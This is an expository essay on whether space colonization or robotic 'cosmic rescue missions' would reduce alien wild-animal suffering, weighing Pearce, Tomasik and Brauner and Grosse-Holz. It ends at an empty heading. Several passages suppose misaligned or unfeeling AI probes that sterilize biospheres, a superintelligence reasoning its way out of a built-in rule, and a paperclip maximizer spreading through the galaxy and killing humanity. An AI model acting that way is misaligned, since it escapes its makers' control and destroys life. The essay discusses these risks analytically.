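# Cosmic rescue missions: could space colonization reduce alien suffering?

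## What is a cosmic rescue mission, and what is the case for one?

A cosmic rescue mission is a mission, probably robotic, to relieve the suffering of sentient life on other worlds. The British philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase. "Sentient" means capable of experiences that feel good or bad. No such mission exists, and nobody has found life beyond Earth, so for now the subject belongs to moral philosophy.

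The idea starts with wild animals on Earth, which suffer from hunger, disease, parasites and predators. Many species bear far more young than can survive, so a great many animals die soon after birth. Writers on wild animal suffering disagree about whether it outweighs the pleasure in wild lives, and death rates alone can't settle that. But if natural selection has produced such lives here, it may also have produced them on other planets where no species can reduce the suffering.

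Much of the concern for those lives comes from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Pearce holds a strict version, negative utilitarianism, on which ending suffering is all that ultimately matters. Since his 1995 manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he has argued for ending it by rewriting the genes of humans and every other animal. Brian Tomasik, an American researcher and essayist, also gives priority to preventing suffering, but he is wary of space colonization. This is the spread of humans, their descendants or their machines to other planets and stars, with use of the resources there. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces. He fears s-risks, which are risks of suffering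 on a scale far beyond all that Earth has contained so far. Pearce writes little about s-risks. He thinks that phasing out suffering would remove the nastier ones, though in *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection of posts on his website HedWeb, he admits that this reasoning is "awfully convenient".

A civilization that can reach another star to help can also settle there, mine it or build on it, so it makes little sense to judge rescue apart from colonization. The test has to be whether colonization removes more suffering than it adds, compared with what would happen otherwise. The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković points out in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, a critic of expansion, that if humanity stays home and dies out, wild animals will go on suffering on Earth and on other habitable planets. However, Ćirković assumes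 that the animals on other planets exist, which Pearce has to argue for.

### Pearce's argument

The fullest version of the case is an undated reply to the thirty-second objection to *The Hedonistic Imperative* in HedWeb's *Objections*. Pearce writes that if Earth held the only sentient life within reach, or if other worlds had nothing beyond microbes, ending suffering here would fulfill the whole duty, and people could "retreat into our own private nirvanas". The case therefore depends on there being creatures elsewhere that suffer and, like every species on Earth except humans, can do nothing about it. Present instruments could not detect them, so Pearce has to argue for their existence from theory.

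Pearce is least sure about the origin of life. Life appeared early in Earth's 4.6-billion-year history, which suggests that it starts easily, but he acknowledges that this may be misleading. Nobody can explain how the RNA chemistry that preceded DNA arose. The first life and the first complex cells may have resulted from separate, very unlikely chains of events.

He is more confident about chemistry. He thinks any life that arises by itself must be carbon-based, because no other element can match the ways carbon atoms bond. He thinks it probably also needs liquid water. But he says we can't assume either once organisms start building silicon robots and digital minds.

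If such life becomes multicellular and starts to move about, it has to sort what it meets into things to approach and things to avoid. A single scale from pleasure to pain, built into a nervous system, does this efficiently. If early alien life acquired the molecular machinery for this scale by chance, natural selection would plausibly have kept it, as it did on Earth. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an interview for the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary, Pearce and Joy (2025) also claim that aliens might conceivably see colours reversed relative to humans, but that evolution could not reverse their pleasure and pain.

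Pearce's wider programme makes it harder for him to argue that aliens suffer. In The World Transformed's *High-Tech Jainism* (2014), he writes that suffering, as far as anyone knows, plays no irreplaceable role in an intelligent agent, since a robot can avoid damage without feeling anything. His programme depends on this, because otherwise abolishing suffering would cripple the animals concerned. But if other signalling systems can do the same job, evolution on another planet might have produced one of them. Evolution need not find the efficient solution, and there is only one known biosphere to generalize from. In his reply, Pearce asks whether extraterrestrials might be unfeeling automata, but answers only that sentience is the likelier guess.

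Next comes convergent evolution, the tendency of unrelated lineages to arrive at similar solutions under similar conditions. Complex life can arise only in a fairly narrow range of habitats, Pearce reasons, so alien animals may be less exotic than astrobiologists suppose, and the methods that work on Earth should work on them. He has several in mind:

- editing the genes that set sensitivity to pain, and spreading the edits through wild populations with gene drives, which are engineered genes that nearly all offspring inherit;
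- contraception, in place of starvation and predation, to limit numbers;
- altering predators so that they eat plants.

Nobody has tried to gene-edit a whole ecosystem, even on Earth. Convergent evolution also doesn't guarantee the genetic similarity that gene editing would require. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes through different genes, and alien life might not use DNA at all. At most, the general plan would carry over, and the rescuers would have to work out the molecular details from scratch when they arrived.

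They would get there by self-replicating probe, a robotic spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and spreads from star to star. The galaxy has some 400 billion stars and is about 100,000 light years across, and Pearce expects the job to take millions or perhaps tens of millions of years. He regards the engineering as feasible and well studied. He finds the politics daunting, since the cohesion required over such a time "eclipses anything human society could organise today". The accelerating expansion of space also limits how far the probes could go. The reachable universe, the part of space that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to, may be no larger than the local supercluster of galaxies.

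Anyone would pull a drowning toddler out of the water, even though the child might, for all they know, grow up to be Hitler's grandfather. Pearce argues that not knowing the remote consequences is no excuse for standing by, and that neither distance nor species changes the reason to help. He concludes that there is a "presumptive case" for ending extreme suffering wherever it occurs. He grants that intervening has risks, but thinks that failing to intervene has them too and can be as culpable.

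"Presumptive" is the right word because the toddler example applies only to consequences that nobody can foresee, where the chance of saving a future tyrant roughly cancels out the chance of saving a future benefactor. It doesn't apply when there are particular reasons to expect a rescue to do harm, as Tomasik thinks there are with space colonization.

Pearce also reverses the case by making Earth the planet in need of rescue. His 2014 essay imagines an alien civilization that has abolished ageing, disease and every unpleasant experience. Its members made one catastrophic moral mistake by turning inward too soon, when they could have sent a rescue mission to Earth. In The Philosophy Forum's *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, he calls it a tragedy that no such mission came, since it could have prevented 540 million years of suffering. The reversal is persuasive because it is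 hard to approve of non-interference when we think of the suffering on Earth that it would have allowed, but it adds no evidence that sentient life exists elsewhere.

Pearce admits that his chain of reasoning contains "a lot of ifs". These matter less across a galaxy of 400 billion stars than they would for a single planet, since a one-in-a-billion chance per star would still leave about 400 systems with suffering animals in this galaxy alone. But nobody knows whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a billion billion billion, because no one can explain how life begins. Pearce, who coined the phrase "cosmic rescue mission", now leans cautiously towards Rare Earthism, the view that life like Earth's is extremely uncommon. His 2025 postings on HedWeb give as his main reason what the engineer Eric Drexler called the "thermodynamic miracle" of life's beginning. He therefore suspects that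 there is nobody to rescue, and his argument concerns what would follow if he is wrong.

### Would someone else do it better?

Pearce was replying to Tom Murcko, who grants Pearce's ethics and asks what happens if the universe is crowded. If millions of intelligent species exist, some are almost certainly smarter than humans and at least as determined, with goals that cover the whole universe.

Some alien species wiser than humans may want to abolish suffering by the same means as Pearce. Murcko thinks this possible if there are moral truths that sufficiently intelligent beings tend to discover. Those species would do the work better, making human help redundant. Others may share the aim but prefer different means, and Murcko argues that humans should trust their wiser judgement, even if their method includes eliminating life on Earth. Some species will surely want something else altogether,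 in which case the most advanced will prevail whatever humans do, and human successes will be "local and temporary". But Murcko acknowledges that if every species left the work to a wiser one, nobody would do it, and that several species might complete it faster than one.

Pearce disputes the figure of "millions". Such figures come from the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by several fractions (stars with planets, suitable planets on which life appears, and so on) and by the average lifetime of a civilization that can communicate. Several of these factors are guesses. The Fermi paradox also counts against high estimates. If there were so many civilizations, we would expect to see evidence of them, but searches of the sky have found no signals, no artefacts, and no sign of a civilization drawing on the energy of an entire galaxy. Pearce concedes that aliens may have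 no wish to expand, or that humans may not know what to look for. Still, he concludes "(very) tentatively" that no spacefaring civilization exists within a few billion light years, so any rescue is up to humans.

If he is right about the silence, Murcko's objection loses its force, but the reply leaves a narrow window. An empty sky is evidence that technological civilizations are rare. It is also what one would see if life of every kind were rare, and then a rescue mission has no one to visit. For the mission to have a purpose, evolution must fairly often get as far as animals that suffer and hardly ever as far as builders of starships. Earth's own history fits that picture well enough, with half a billion years of animals before a single technological species. Yet Pearce says plainly that no one knows where the biggest evolutionary bottlenecks lie. (The silence bears as well on whether anyone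 else would colonize this region if humans did not, which is a question of strategy.)

### Rescuers that feel nothing

In the forum discussion, Pearce hoped that "future transhumans", people whom technology has carried beyond present human limits, would send out robots on the missions. He developed the proposal in May 2025 at a conference on AI, animals and digital minds, which the EA Forum listed as taking place at University College London. Pearce (2025), in *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, calls human spacefaring "unrealistic" and leaves the whole task to AI. He adds the claim that the robots are "digital zombies", using "zombie" in the philosopher's sense of something that behaves intelligently but experiences nothing.

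The claim rests on what philosophers and neuroscientists call the binding problem, the question of why the activity of a human brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells adds up to one unified experience rather than billions of separate ones. In the interview, Pearce and Joy grant for the sake of argument that every 1 and 0 in a computer is a tiny speck of experience. Running a program would rearrange the specks, but nothing would join them into a subject, even with more speed or more code. Pearce believes brains avoid this problem because their neurons enter quantum superpositions, which are single states rather than collections of parts. In his view, digital computers can't do the same because they work only when quantum effects of that kind become negligible.

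Pearce acknowledges that this is a minority view. The thought experiment applies equally to brains as textbooks describe them, so anyone who expects ordinary neuroscience to explain the unity of experience has no reason to rule it out in computers. The quantum half of the theory also has a timing problem, because superpositions in a warm, wet brain presumably last femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) or less, while perception takes tens of milliseconds. Pearce has proposed an interference experiment that would settle the matter, but nobody has carried it out. In 2025 postings, he conceded that he may be "catastrophically wrong". That possibility matters because if digital machines can suffer, we would have to worry about the suffering of the probes too, which would copy themselves for millions of years.

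If he is right, machines that feel nothing would need a way to tell the sentient from the insentient. He raises this problem himself in the London slides, where he also asks what the physical signature of suffering is. He answers in the postings that, with a sound theory of consciousness, engineers could build an insentient AI that reliably detects sentient beings and treats them kindly. That seems fair as far as it goes, since a smoke alarm can detect smoke without smelling it.

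But people designed smoke alarms after encountering smoke, and they would have to design the probes before encountering any alien animal. In posts on HedWeb (2026), Pearce argues that *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, is sentient. He points to its liking for morphine and to the opioid receptors, genes and signalling chemicals it shares with humans. Common descent makes this a reasonable inference. An alien animal would share no ancestor with life on Earth, so most of that evidence would disappear. Behaviour would be a poor substitute if, as Pearce holds, robots can act as if in pain and feel nothing. The probes would therefore depend on a theory of consciousness settled before departure, and nothing on board could detect an error in it. Pearce grants in the interview that an unfeeling superintelligence could fill the world with bliss or with misery "without any understanding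 of what it was really doing".

### Retire or reprogram?

In his London talk, Pearce describes two things the machines could do when they arrived. They could reprogram the ecosystem, keeping its animals alive in a form that no longer suffers, or they could "retire" it, ending its sentient life. He rules out retirement as "politically unacceptable".

That is an argument from public opinion, and it fits how he reasons about Earth. On the forum he says he would not be sad to see the cat family go peacefully extinct, but most people are aghast at the idea, so he proposes to keep tigers and alter them genetically. By his own ethics the options are nearly equal, since both bring suffering to zero, and retirement is far less work. Describing the standard charge against negative utilitarianism, he writes that "omnicide is easier than genetically reprogramming the biosphere". A planet ten thousand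 light years away has no public to object as cat lovers do on Earth, and nobody will be able to recall the machines that reach it. In science fiction, probes that sterilize every living world they find are called berserkers.

Pearce discussed this danger in February 2026 at a meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (Pearce, 2026) lists a superintelligence that aims to abolish suffering as a potential existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of life. Pearce asks whether it should reprogram suffering life or retire it, and then asks, "What's the difference?" In posts from the same year, he considers how large the risk is but leaves the question open.

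Pearce sees a separate danger in machines built to maximize happiness on balance, as classical utilitarianism recommends. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Qualia Computing, 2019) explains that a strict classical utilitarian with mature technology might feel bound to launch self-replicating probes that convert all the matter they reach into "utilitronium", matter and energy optimized for raw bliss. The probes would convert happy civilizations as well as miserable ones. Pearce thinks negative utilitarianism has the advantage of creating no such duty, since it requires nothing more where nobody suffers.

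He proposes two protections against both dangers. The first is genetic reform that would make everyone love life, so that fewer people would want to end it. The second is that the sanctity of all sentient life should be established "both in law and in code", binding machines as well as people. He calls this high-tech Jainism, after the Indian religion whose monks sweep the ground in front of them to avoid stepping on insects.

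It is odd for a negative utilitarian to want life treated as inviolable, and *High-Tech Jainism* (Pearce and Davis, 2023) explains why Pearce does. He doesn't believe that life is literally sacred. He thinks that, because human nature is frail, people who treat life as inviolable will cause less suffering than people who allow themselves exceptions, and he cites the history of the twentieth century in support. That is a respectable argument for human legislators, but it transfers badly to a superintelligence, which might not share the frailty and could work out that its makers regarded the rule as a useful fiction. The rule would hold only if somebody had built it in so firmly that the machine could not reason its way out of it.

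The code would also need careful wording. Pearce says that phasing out predation without violence respects the sanctity of life, and his plan for Earth includes contraception for whole species. But a probe could use contraception to end all sentient life on a planet without killing any animals. To rule that out, the code would have to protect the continuation of sentient life as well as the lives of existing animals, and negative utilitarianism gives no direct reason to want sentient life to continue.

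## Why does Tomasik expect colonization to add more suffering than it removes?

Tomasik thinks a civilization that sent rescuers would probably cause more suffering elsewhere than they relieved, even if they treated every alien animal as Pearce would wish. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which he last updated in 2019, he gives a 70% chance that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate is a personal judgement, not based on a model, and it considers only suffering. Tomasik grants in a footnote that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people think this makes up for the risk.

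Tomasik's 70% estimate looks too low in one sense. Colonization adds beings who can suffer, and hardly any life is free of suffering, so the philosopher Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, considers it trivially true that suffering would increase. He would call colonization a catastrophe only if it made lives vastly worse on the whole than they would otherwise have been. Anyone who weighs happiness against suffering can therefore accept Tomasik's estimate and still want to colonize, but a negative utilitarian such as Pearce can't, because for him the added suffering is what counts. Tomasik goes no higher than 70% because colonization might also remove existing suffering, most obviously through rescue missions.

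### Is there anyone to rescue?

Tomasik calls cosmic rescue "a nice idea" but raises three doubts about it. One is that nobody has found any aliens. NASA's *Life, Here and Beyond* states that nobody has ever found life beyond Earth, and Space Daily's *After nearly 70 years of searching, humanity has found no confirmed evidence* (2026) reported that this was still true as of September.

Two possible signs of alien life received wide publicity in 2025. Astronomers reported possible traces of dimethyl sulfide or a related molecule, both associated with life on Earth, in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b. NASA then announced that a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls had mineral rings of a kind that microbes often produce on Earth. The philosopher of science Peter Vickers and his colleagues polled hundreds of astrobiologists within days of each announcement. According to his ScienceAlert article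 *We Surveyed Scientists About Aliens. Their Answers Were Revealing* (2026), only 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found life on K2-18b, and 15.1% agreed for Mars. Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025) rejected the K2-18b claim outright in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*.

Either sign, even if genuine, could come from microbes, which don't need rescuing. A confirmed find on Mars would still matter indirectly. NASA reasons that if life had started twice around one star, it would very likely be common in the universe.

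Tomasik also doubts that aliens would suffer as animals on Earth do. Most might resemble bacteria or plants, and intelligent ones might lack the kinds of emotions people care about. Experts are more hopeful about alien life in general than about any particular discovery. *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025) cites an earlier survey by Vickers and colleagues in which 86.6% of astrobiologists thought basic alien life probably exists, 67.4% thought complex life does and 58.2% thought intelligent life does. These opinions are about whether life exists anywhere, not whether it exists within reach of a probe. Tomasik doesn't press his doubt about alien suffering very hard. He thinks it moderately likely that consciousness tends to arise in intelligent civilizations, because it seems useful for planning and may have evolved more than once among animals on Earth.

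Tomasik also doubts that people would choose to carry out rescue missions. He expects that environmentalists would want alien habitats left alone, and that others would not want to spend the energy unless they planned to mine the planets.

All of this lowers the expected benefit of rescue, perhaps to nearly nothing. But a probe that searched the galaxy and found nobody would not add any suffering. To show that colonization is probably harmful, and not just that rescue may be pointless, Tomasik needs reasons to think that colonizers would create suffering themselves.

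### Why spreading life is easier than rescuing it

One reason is that some people want to fill the galaxy with life. Colonizers might terraform planets, altering their air and climate so that plants and animals from Earth could live there. They might also practise directed panspermia, deliberately sending microbes or other seeds of life to lifeless planets. Tomasik (2014) describes several advocates of spreading life in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*. The chemist Michael Mautner proposes a "panbiotic ethics" that aims to maximize the amount of life over all future time, measured in kilogram-years, though he adds that its quality matters too. The physicist Claudius Gros defends his seeding proposal, the Genesis Project, on the ground that "life is beautiful". Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel, who suggested in 1973 that aliens might have seeded the Earth, seemed to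 favour seeding other planets if humanity became convinced that it was alone in the galaxy.

Tomasik expects seeding planets with life to add more suffering than rescue missions would remove, for several reasons. More planets can probably support life than already have it. We know that life from Earth can produce sentient animals, but we can only guess whether alien life can. Small capsules of microbes are also easier to send than probes that can re-engineer, or even destroy, a biosphere.

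A probe sent to seed life would have a simpler task than one sent to rescue alien animals. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) describes a scheme in which lasers push a lightweight craft to high speed by shining on its sail, a magnetic or electric sail slows it at the other end, and it releases microbes, which then multiply unaided. The cost is fairly low because nobody has to travel with the craft. Rescuers, by contrast, would have to re-engineer an unfamiliar biosphere and make sure that the changes lasted. A seeding programme can also create a great deal of life even if it fails on most of its planets, and one determined group could run it without anyone else's agreement.

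The capsule would carry only microbes, however. On Earth, the first animals appeared some three billion years or more after the first life. Seeded microbes would have to survive and evolve into animals before anyone took the planet apart for its materials. Sivula, a philosopher at the University of Turku, suggests that a payload could be designed to give evolution a head start, but notes that consciousness, or the way suffering works on Earth, might be an unlucky anomaly that seeded planets would not repeat. Still, Sivula takes the danger seriously. A trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog up to 20,000, but only a handful of the young reach adulthood, and similar pressures could produce similar lives elsewhere. Sivula concludes that humanity should hold off on seeding until research has settled whether suffering prevails in nature and whether seeding could avoid it.

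An unlikely outcome can still matter if its scale is large enough. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million (0.0001%) chance that colonizers will spread wildlife over a million Earth-sized planets. The expected result is one more Earth's worth of wild animals, which would cancel the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering on Earth. But a one-in-a-million chance of relieving suffering on a million inhabited planets has an expected benefit of the same size. Remote possibilities can therefore dominate the result, and whether they make it better or worse depends on whether seeding is likelier than rescue, and by how much.

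Tomasik's comparison depends heavily on how common life is. If life is everywhere, there are many animals to rescue and few suitable planets left to seed. Colonizers could seed many planets but rescue almost no animals if life is very rare, because nearly every habitable planet would be empty. Pearce now leans towards the view that life is very rare, the case in which Tomasik's comparison is strongest.

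### Suffering inside computers

Tomasik expects most spacefaring life to be digital, so he doesn't expect wildlife to be the main problem. Terraforming a planet would take at least thousands of years by the estimates he cites, while he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most. Digital minds also don't need breathable air, and he thinks a civilization able to send microbes to the stars would send self-replicating machines as well. Close to 100% of planets might be convertible into computers, far more than could ever support a forest.

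Some of those computers might run simulations of sentient creatures. People who miss nature might build virtual wildernesses and stock them with animals whose digital brains work like real ones. Biologists might rerun evolution to see how it unfolds. An AI trying to estimate what kinds of aliens exist might simulate life on a vast number of planets. An AI preparing for war might simulate battles, including the soldiers, in enough detail to predict the winner. Tomasik thinks simulations run by humanity's descendants would be more likely to contain suffering than those run by aliens, because people tend to simulate creatures similar to themselves.

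A simulation need not be that detailed. Characters in today's video games act hurt, but nobody supposes that they are, and a virtual deer seen from a distance doesn't need a simulated brain. Tomasik expects games to become more detailed because players want realism. His case is stronger for scientific and military simulations, where leaving out a creature's inner workings might make the results wrong.

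Suffering could also arise without anyone intending to create a sentient being. A suffering subroutine is a sentient process that suffers inside a larger computer system. Tomasik's example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from signals that work as rewards and penalties. If an advanced AI found such learners useful, it might run enormous numbers of them as components, and some might be similar enough to the pain systems in animal brains to count as suffering. As with factory farming, the suffering would be a by-product of something useful, and the victims would have no power to object. They would also be much harder to notice than farm animals. However, penalty signals might never hurt. Pearce's robot, which avoids damage without feeling anything, is a reason to think that they need not.

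### The energy argument

Tomasik would still expect colonization to increase total suffering even if every planet within reach had suffering animals and the colonizers were committed to helping them. His reason is that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of the energy its star gives off, and a civilization that captured the rest could run vastly more computation than all the brains in the biosphere.

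Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The Sun emits about 386 trillion trillion watts in total, according to *energy from sun*, a page from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research. At Earth's distance, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*. Multiplying that by the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun gives about 170,000 trillion watts.

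Suppose that colonizers end all suffering on an Earth-like planet and then use its star's entire output for computing. If the computers caused as much suffering per watt as the biosphere did, they would add 2.2 billion times as much suffering as the colonizers removed. To avoid adding more than they removed, the colonizers would have to keep suffering per watt to one part in 2.2 billion of the biosphere's level. If only one star in a million had such a planet and the colonizers used every star, that limit would be a million times lower. Most stars are much dimmer than the Sun, which reduces the ratio of added to removed suffering, but for a star with a thousandth of the Sun's output it would still be about two million to one.

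These figures are only an illustration, and they assume that suffering scales with energy use, which it might not. A computer that uses its power to forecast the weather may not suffer at all, however large it is, because suffering presumably depends on what kind of process is running. The assumption could also underestimate suffering in computers. Most of the sunlight that reaches Earth warms rock, air and water rather than powering animals, so a machine that devoted all its power to running minds could contain far more suffering per watt than a biosphere.

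The more serious weakness is that the colonizers would have some control over how much suffering their computers produced. A civilization that cared enough about alien animals to cross the galaxy for them would presumably also care about suffering in its own computers. It could refuse to run programs that suffer, and then the amount of energy would not matter. Tomasik's imagined colonizers are committed to relieving wild animals, but he doesn't say that they also care about software. To prevent suffering there, they would need to know which programs suffer, and everyone with access to a star's worth of power would have to obey the rule. With a margin of one part in two billion, even rare lapses could outweigh the suffering the rescue prevented.

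If the argument holds, the balance is worse than 70 to 30 suggests, because those odds cover only whether colonization increases or reduces suffering, not by how much. The increase could be billions of times larger than any reduction a rescue could achieve. The essay describes one possible benefit on a comparable scale. Tomasik gives roughly a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to see suffering in large parts of the physical universe, well outside animals and computers. In that case, an advanced civilization might learn to re-engineer the processes responsible, though he admits this is very speculative.

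### Rescuers that don't settle, and machines that don't feel

The energy argument applies to colonizers who capture the output of stars, but not to probes that visit inhabited planets, relieve the animals and build nothing else. Such probes could need very little power. According to Bad Astronomy's *Solar flux*, the sunlight that strikes Earth in less than an hour would meet humanity's energy needs for a year, so Earth receives more than 8,000 times the power that people use. If a rescue station's computers caused as much suffering per watt as the biosphere, the station could therefore use thousands of times as much power as humanity does today before it caused as much suffering as it had prevented.

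Rescue missions wouldn't require humans to survive, since insentient AI of the kind Pearce proposes could continue them alone. So the case for rescue isn't by itself a reason to want humanity to expand into space.

Rescue would be hard to keep separate from colonization for millions of years, because probes that can build a rescue station from local rock can also build a computer from it. A mission that only rescues also needs the most altruism, since it brings nothing home, and Tomasik already doubts that people would pay for rescue unless they could mine the planets as well. His argument allows for such a mission, but he doesn't expect space programmes to take that form.

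Pearce's view of consciousness poses a different problem for Tomasik. If digital computers can't feel anything, then simulated animals and subroutines don't suffer, and the energy argument no longer applies. Colonization could then add suffering only by spreading biological life. The question would be whether colonizers relieved more inhabited planets than they filled with new wildlife, and the numbers on both sides would be far smaller. Terraforming might become more important, though. Tomasik sets it aside largely because he expects digital minds to do the colonizing, but people who believed that such minds felt nothing might insist on sending biological descendants, who would need somewhere to live.

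Relying on this would take great confidence in Pearce's theory. Someone 99% sure that computers can't suffer would still have to allow for a 1% chance that they can. If computers produced as much suffering per watt as the biosphere does, each Sun-like star whose output went into computing would add 2.2 billion biospheres' worth of suffering, and a 1% chance of that is an expected 22 million biospheres' worth.

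### Could a misaligned AI relieve suffering by accident?

The colonizers discussed so far have recognizably human values, but they might instead be the machines of a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips. As it spread through the galaxy, it would destroy any alien wildlife in its path and leave paperclips, which don't suffer. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering might wonder whether this would amount to a rescue.

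Tomasik answers "maybe", but he doubts it. An AI able to take over a galaxy would have to be good at much more than making paperclips. It would have reason to do science, which might include experiments on sentient creatures. It would need to plan, which might involve simulations and suffering subroutines. It would also need a huge workforce of robots to run its mines, factories and power stations, and of scientists and engineers to design them. All these workers would be intelligent and possibly sentient. He thinks an AI too limited for any of this could hardly wipe out humanity.

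Tomasik thinks some such AIs might cause much more suffering than a humane one, since they would have no compassion to restrain them. Others might cause less, especially those whose goal is to minimize something, such as cancer or death. An AI with the goal of minimizing cancer would have no reason to create new animals that could develop it.

Like the energy argument, this reply depends on machines being sentient. If Pearce is right about computers, the robots and simulations would feel nothing. The paperclip maximizer would then end the suffering in every biosphere it reached and add almost none, except through any experiments on living creatures. It would do this by killing everything there, as a berserker would, and it would probably have killed humanity first.

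## Would future rescuers relieve more suffering than they cause?

Tomasik's 70% is not based on a model. Brauner and Grosse-Holz come closer to providing one in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They conclude that making human extinction less likely is probably good on most views that judge actions by their consequences.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that suffering-focused people have a reason to disagree, since colonization multiplies the beings who can suffer. But this reason depends on the universe being empty until humans arrive. If it already contains suffering that future people could relieve, then humanity's survival has an upside even for someone who cares only about suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this upside "may well be larger than the expected downsides".

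This argument resembles Pearce's case for rescue but has little to do with alien animals. One of their examples is that people might come to care about fundamental physics if electrons and the like turn out to have some trace of experience. Another is that we might be living in a computer simulation and find a way to affect whatever lies outside it. They attribute most of the expected benefit to "unknown unknowns", discoveries that nobody can yet describe. Their evidence is that people have repeatedly come to care about more than they used to, with concern for wild animal suffering as a recent example.

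### Two to one, from wild guesses

In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz quantify the argument using what they call "wild guesses". They assume a 20% chance that, with more knowledge and reflection, we would conclude that the universe is already full of beings or things we care about. In that case, 25% of altruistic resources would go to relieving suffering and the rest to creating new value, such as happy lives. They also assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones, such as cruelty or revenge, and that a given amount of resources can relieve as much suffering as it can create.

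Of every 100 units of resources spent on altruistic or anti-altruistic aims, about 2.5 are anti-altruistic and create new suffering. A quarter of the other 97.5 goes to relief, but only in the 20% of cases where there is something to relieve, so the expected relief is nearly 5 units, about twice the new harm.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for the 40-to-1 ratio but give no data. They think people cause most suffering through indifference or laziness, and that far fewer people want others to suffer than want them to be happy. Societies also ban hurting some individuals but don't ban helping them, which further restrains the cruel minority. They admit that this is hard to quantify.

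Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about reducing s-risks, replied to the essay and accepted every number in the estimate except this one. He expects that most agents who spread through space will want more life to exist, and they could add a great deal of suffering while meaning to help. They might think, for instance, that letting an alien species multiply would help it. He would put the ratio at 10 to 1 at most. New harm then rises to 10 units and relief falls to 4.5, so the harm is more than twice the relief.

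The table shows how the result changes with the two disputed guesses, keeping the 25% fixed.

| Chance that there is something to relieve | Altruistic to anti-altruistic spending | Expected relief (per 100 units) | New harm (per 100 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 to 1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 21 to 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 10 to 1 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 10% | 40 to 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The two-to-one result is essentially 40 × 20% × 25%, so roughly halving any of the three guesses removes the advantage, and nobody knows any of them to within a factor of two. Another model in the essay, which projects today's humans and animals into space and counts happiness as well as suffering, is just as sensitive to its assumptions. The future comes out positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives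 small wild animals more weight.

DiGiovanni's 10 to 1 is also a guess, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz partly answer the worry behind it. Conservationists want ecosystems to survive, but they don't want animals to suffer. That leaves room for a compromise, and they give the example of Pearce's programme, which would keep the animals and remove their suffering. But someone has to care enough about suffering to ask for the compromise. DiGiovanni doubts that many would, since a species that unanimously gave suffering such priority would have been less likely to survive and reproduce. He still counts rescue as a point in favour of humanity's survival, and on his numbers it would offset nearly half of the deliberate harm.

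### Suffering that nobody intends

Both versions of the estimate include new suffering only when someone spends resources on anti-altruistic aims. They leave out suffering created as a by-product, which is Tomasik's main worry about simulations and suffering subroutines. Elsewhere in the essay, Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite factory farming and slavery as examples of such suffering, and they note that some of the most discussed s-risks are of this kind. But in the estimate they assume that self-interested spending makes existing beings neither better nor worse off on average, and they include no figure for new beings who suffer because of it.

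Even a little suffering caused by other spending could change the answer. With the original guesses, relief exceeds harm by about 2.4 units for every 100 units spent on altruism and anti-altruism combined. Suppose future agents spend ten times as much, or 1,000 units, on everything else. If each of those units caused 0.25% as much suffering as a unit spent on cruelty, they would add 2.5 units of harm, slightly more than the original advantage.

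It is hard to say whether by-products would reach that level. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that minds designed to feel as much as possible might produce experience orders of magnitude more efficiently than minds designed to do a job. The human brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy, and only a fraction of that supports conscious experience. If cruelty produced suffering a thousand times as efficiently as ordinary work did, by-products in the example would add 1 unit of suffering, which relief would still outweigh. If it were a hundred times as efficient, they would add 10 units, far more than the relief.

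They also expect that even a little concern for working minds would prevent much of their suffering, because most of it could probably be avoided with little loss of productivity. Factory farming is a discouraging precedent. Most people around the world say they are concerned about farm animals, yet 93% of those animals live on factory farms.

DiGiovanni points out that colonizers who mined inhabited planets might also reduce the suffering of alien animals without caring about them, much as the growth of cities has plausibly reduced the number of wild animals on Earth. This would be an unintended form of Pearce's "retirement" option.

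### Too few animals to rescue

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their two-to-one result an upper bound, because the universe may not contain enough suffering to use up a quarter of all altruistic resources. This problem is severe for alien animals, because a planet receives so little of its star's energy. Even if every star had an Earth-like planet, rescuers who could use the entire output of stars would probably run out of animals to help long before they had used a quarter of it.

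The suffering that cruel people could cause isn't limited in this way. Suppose they controlled a millionth of the output of a Sun-like star, and their computers caused only as much suffering per watt as a biosphere does. By the same arithmetic as in the energy argument, they would add about 2,200 biospheres' worth of suffering, while rescuers at the same star could relieve only one. This assumes that computers can suffer. If Pearce is right that they can't, cruel people would need living victims and could do far less harm.

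So unless Pearce is right about computers, the estimate doesn't support rescuing alien animals, even at 40 to 1. It depends on a source of suffering so abundant that a civilization spanning many stars could spend a quarter of its altruistic resources on relieving it. Of the essay's examples, physics fits best.

### Could physics itself be suffering?

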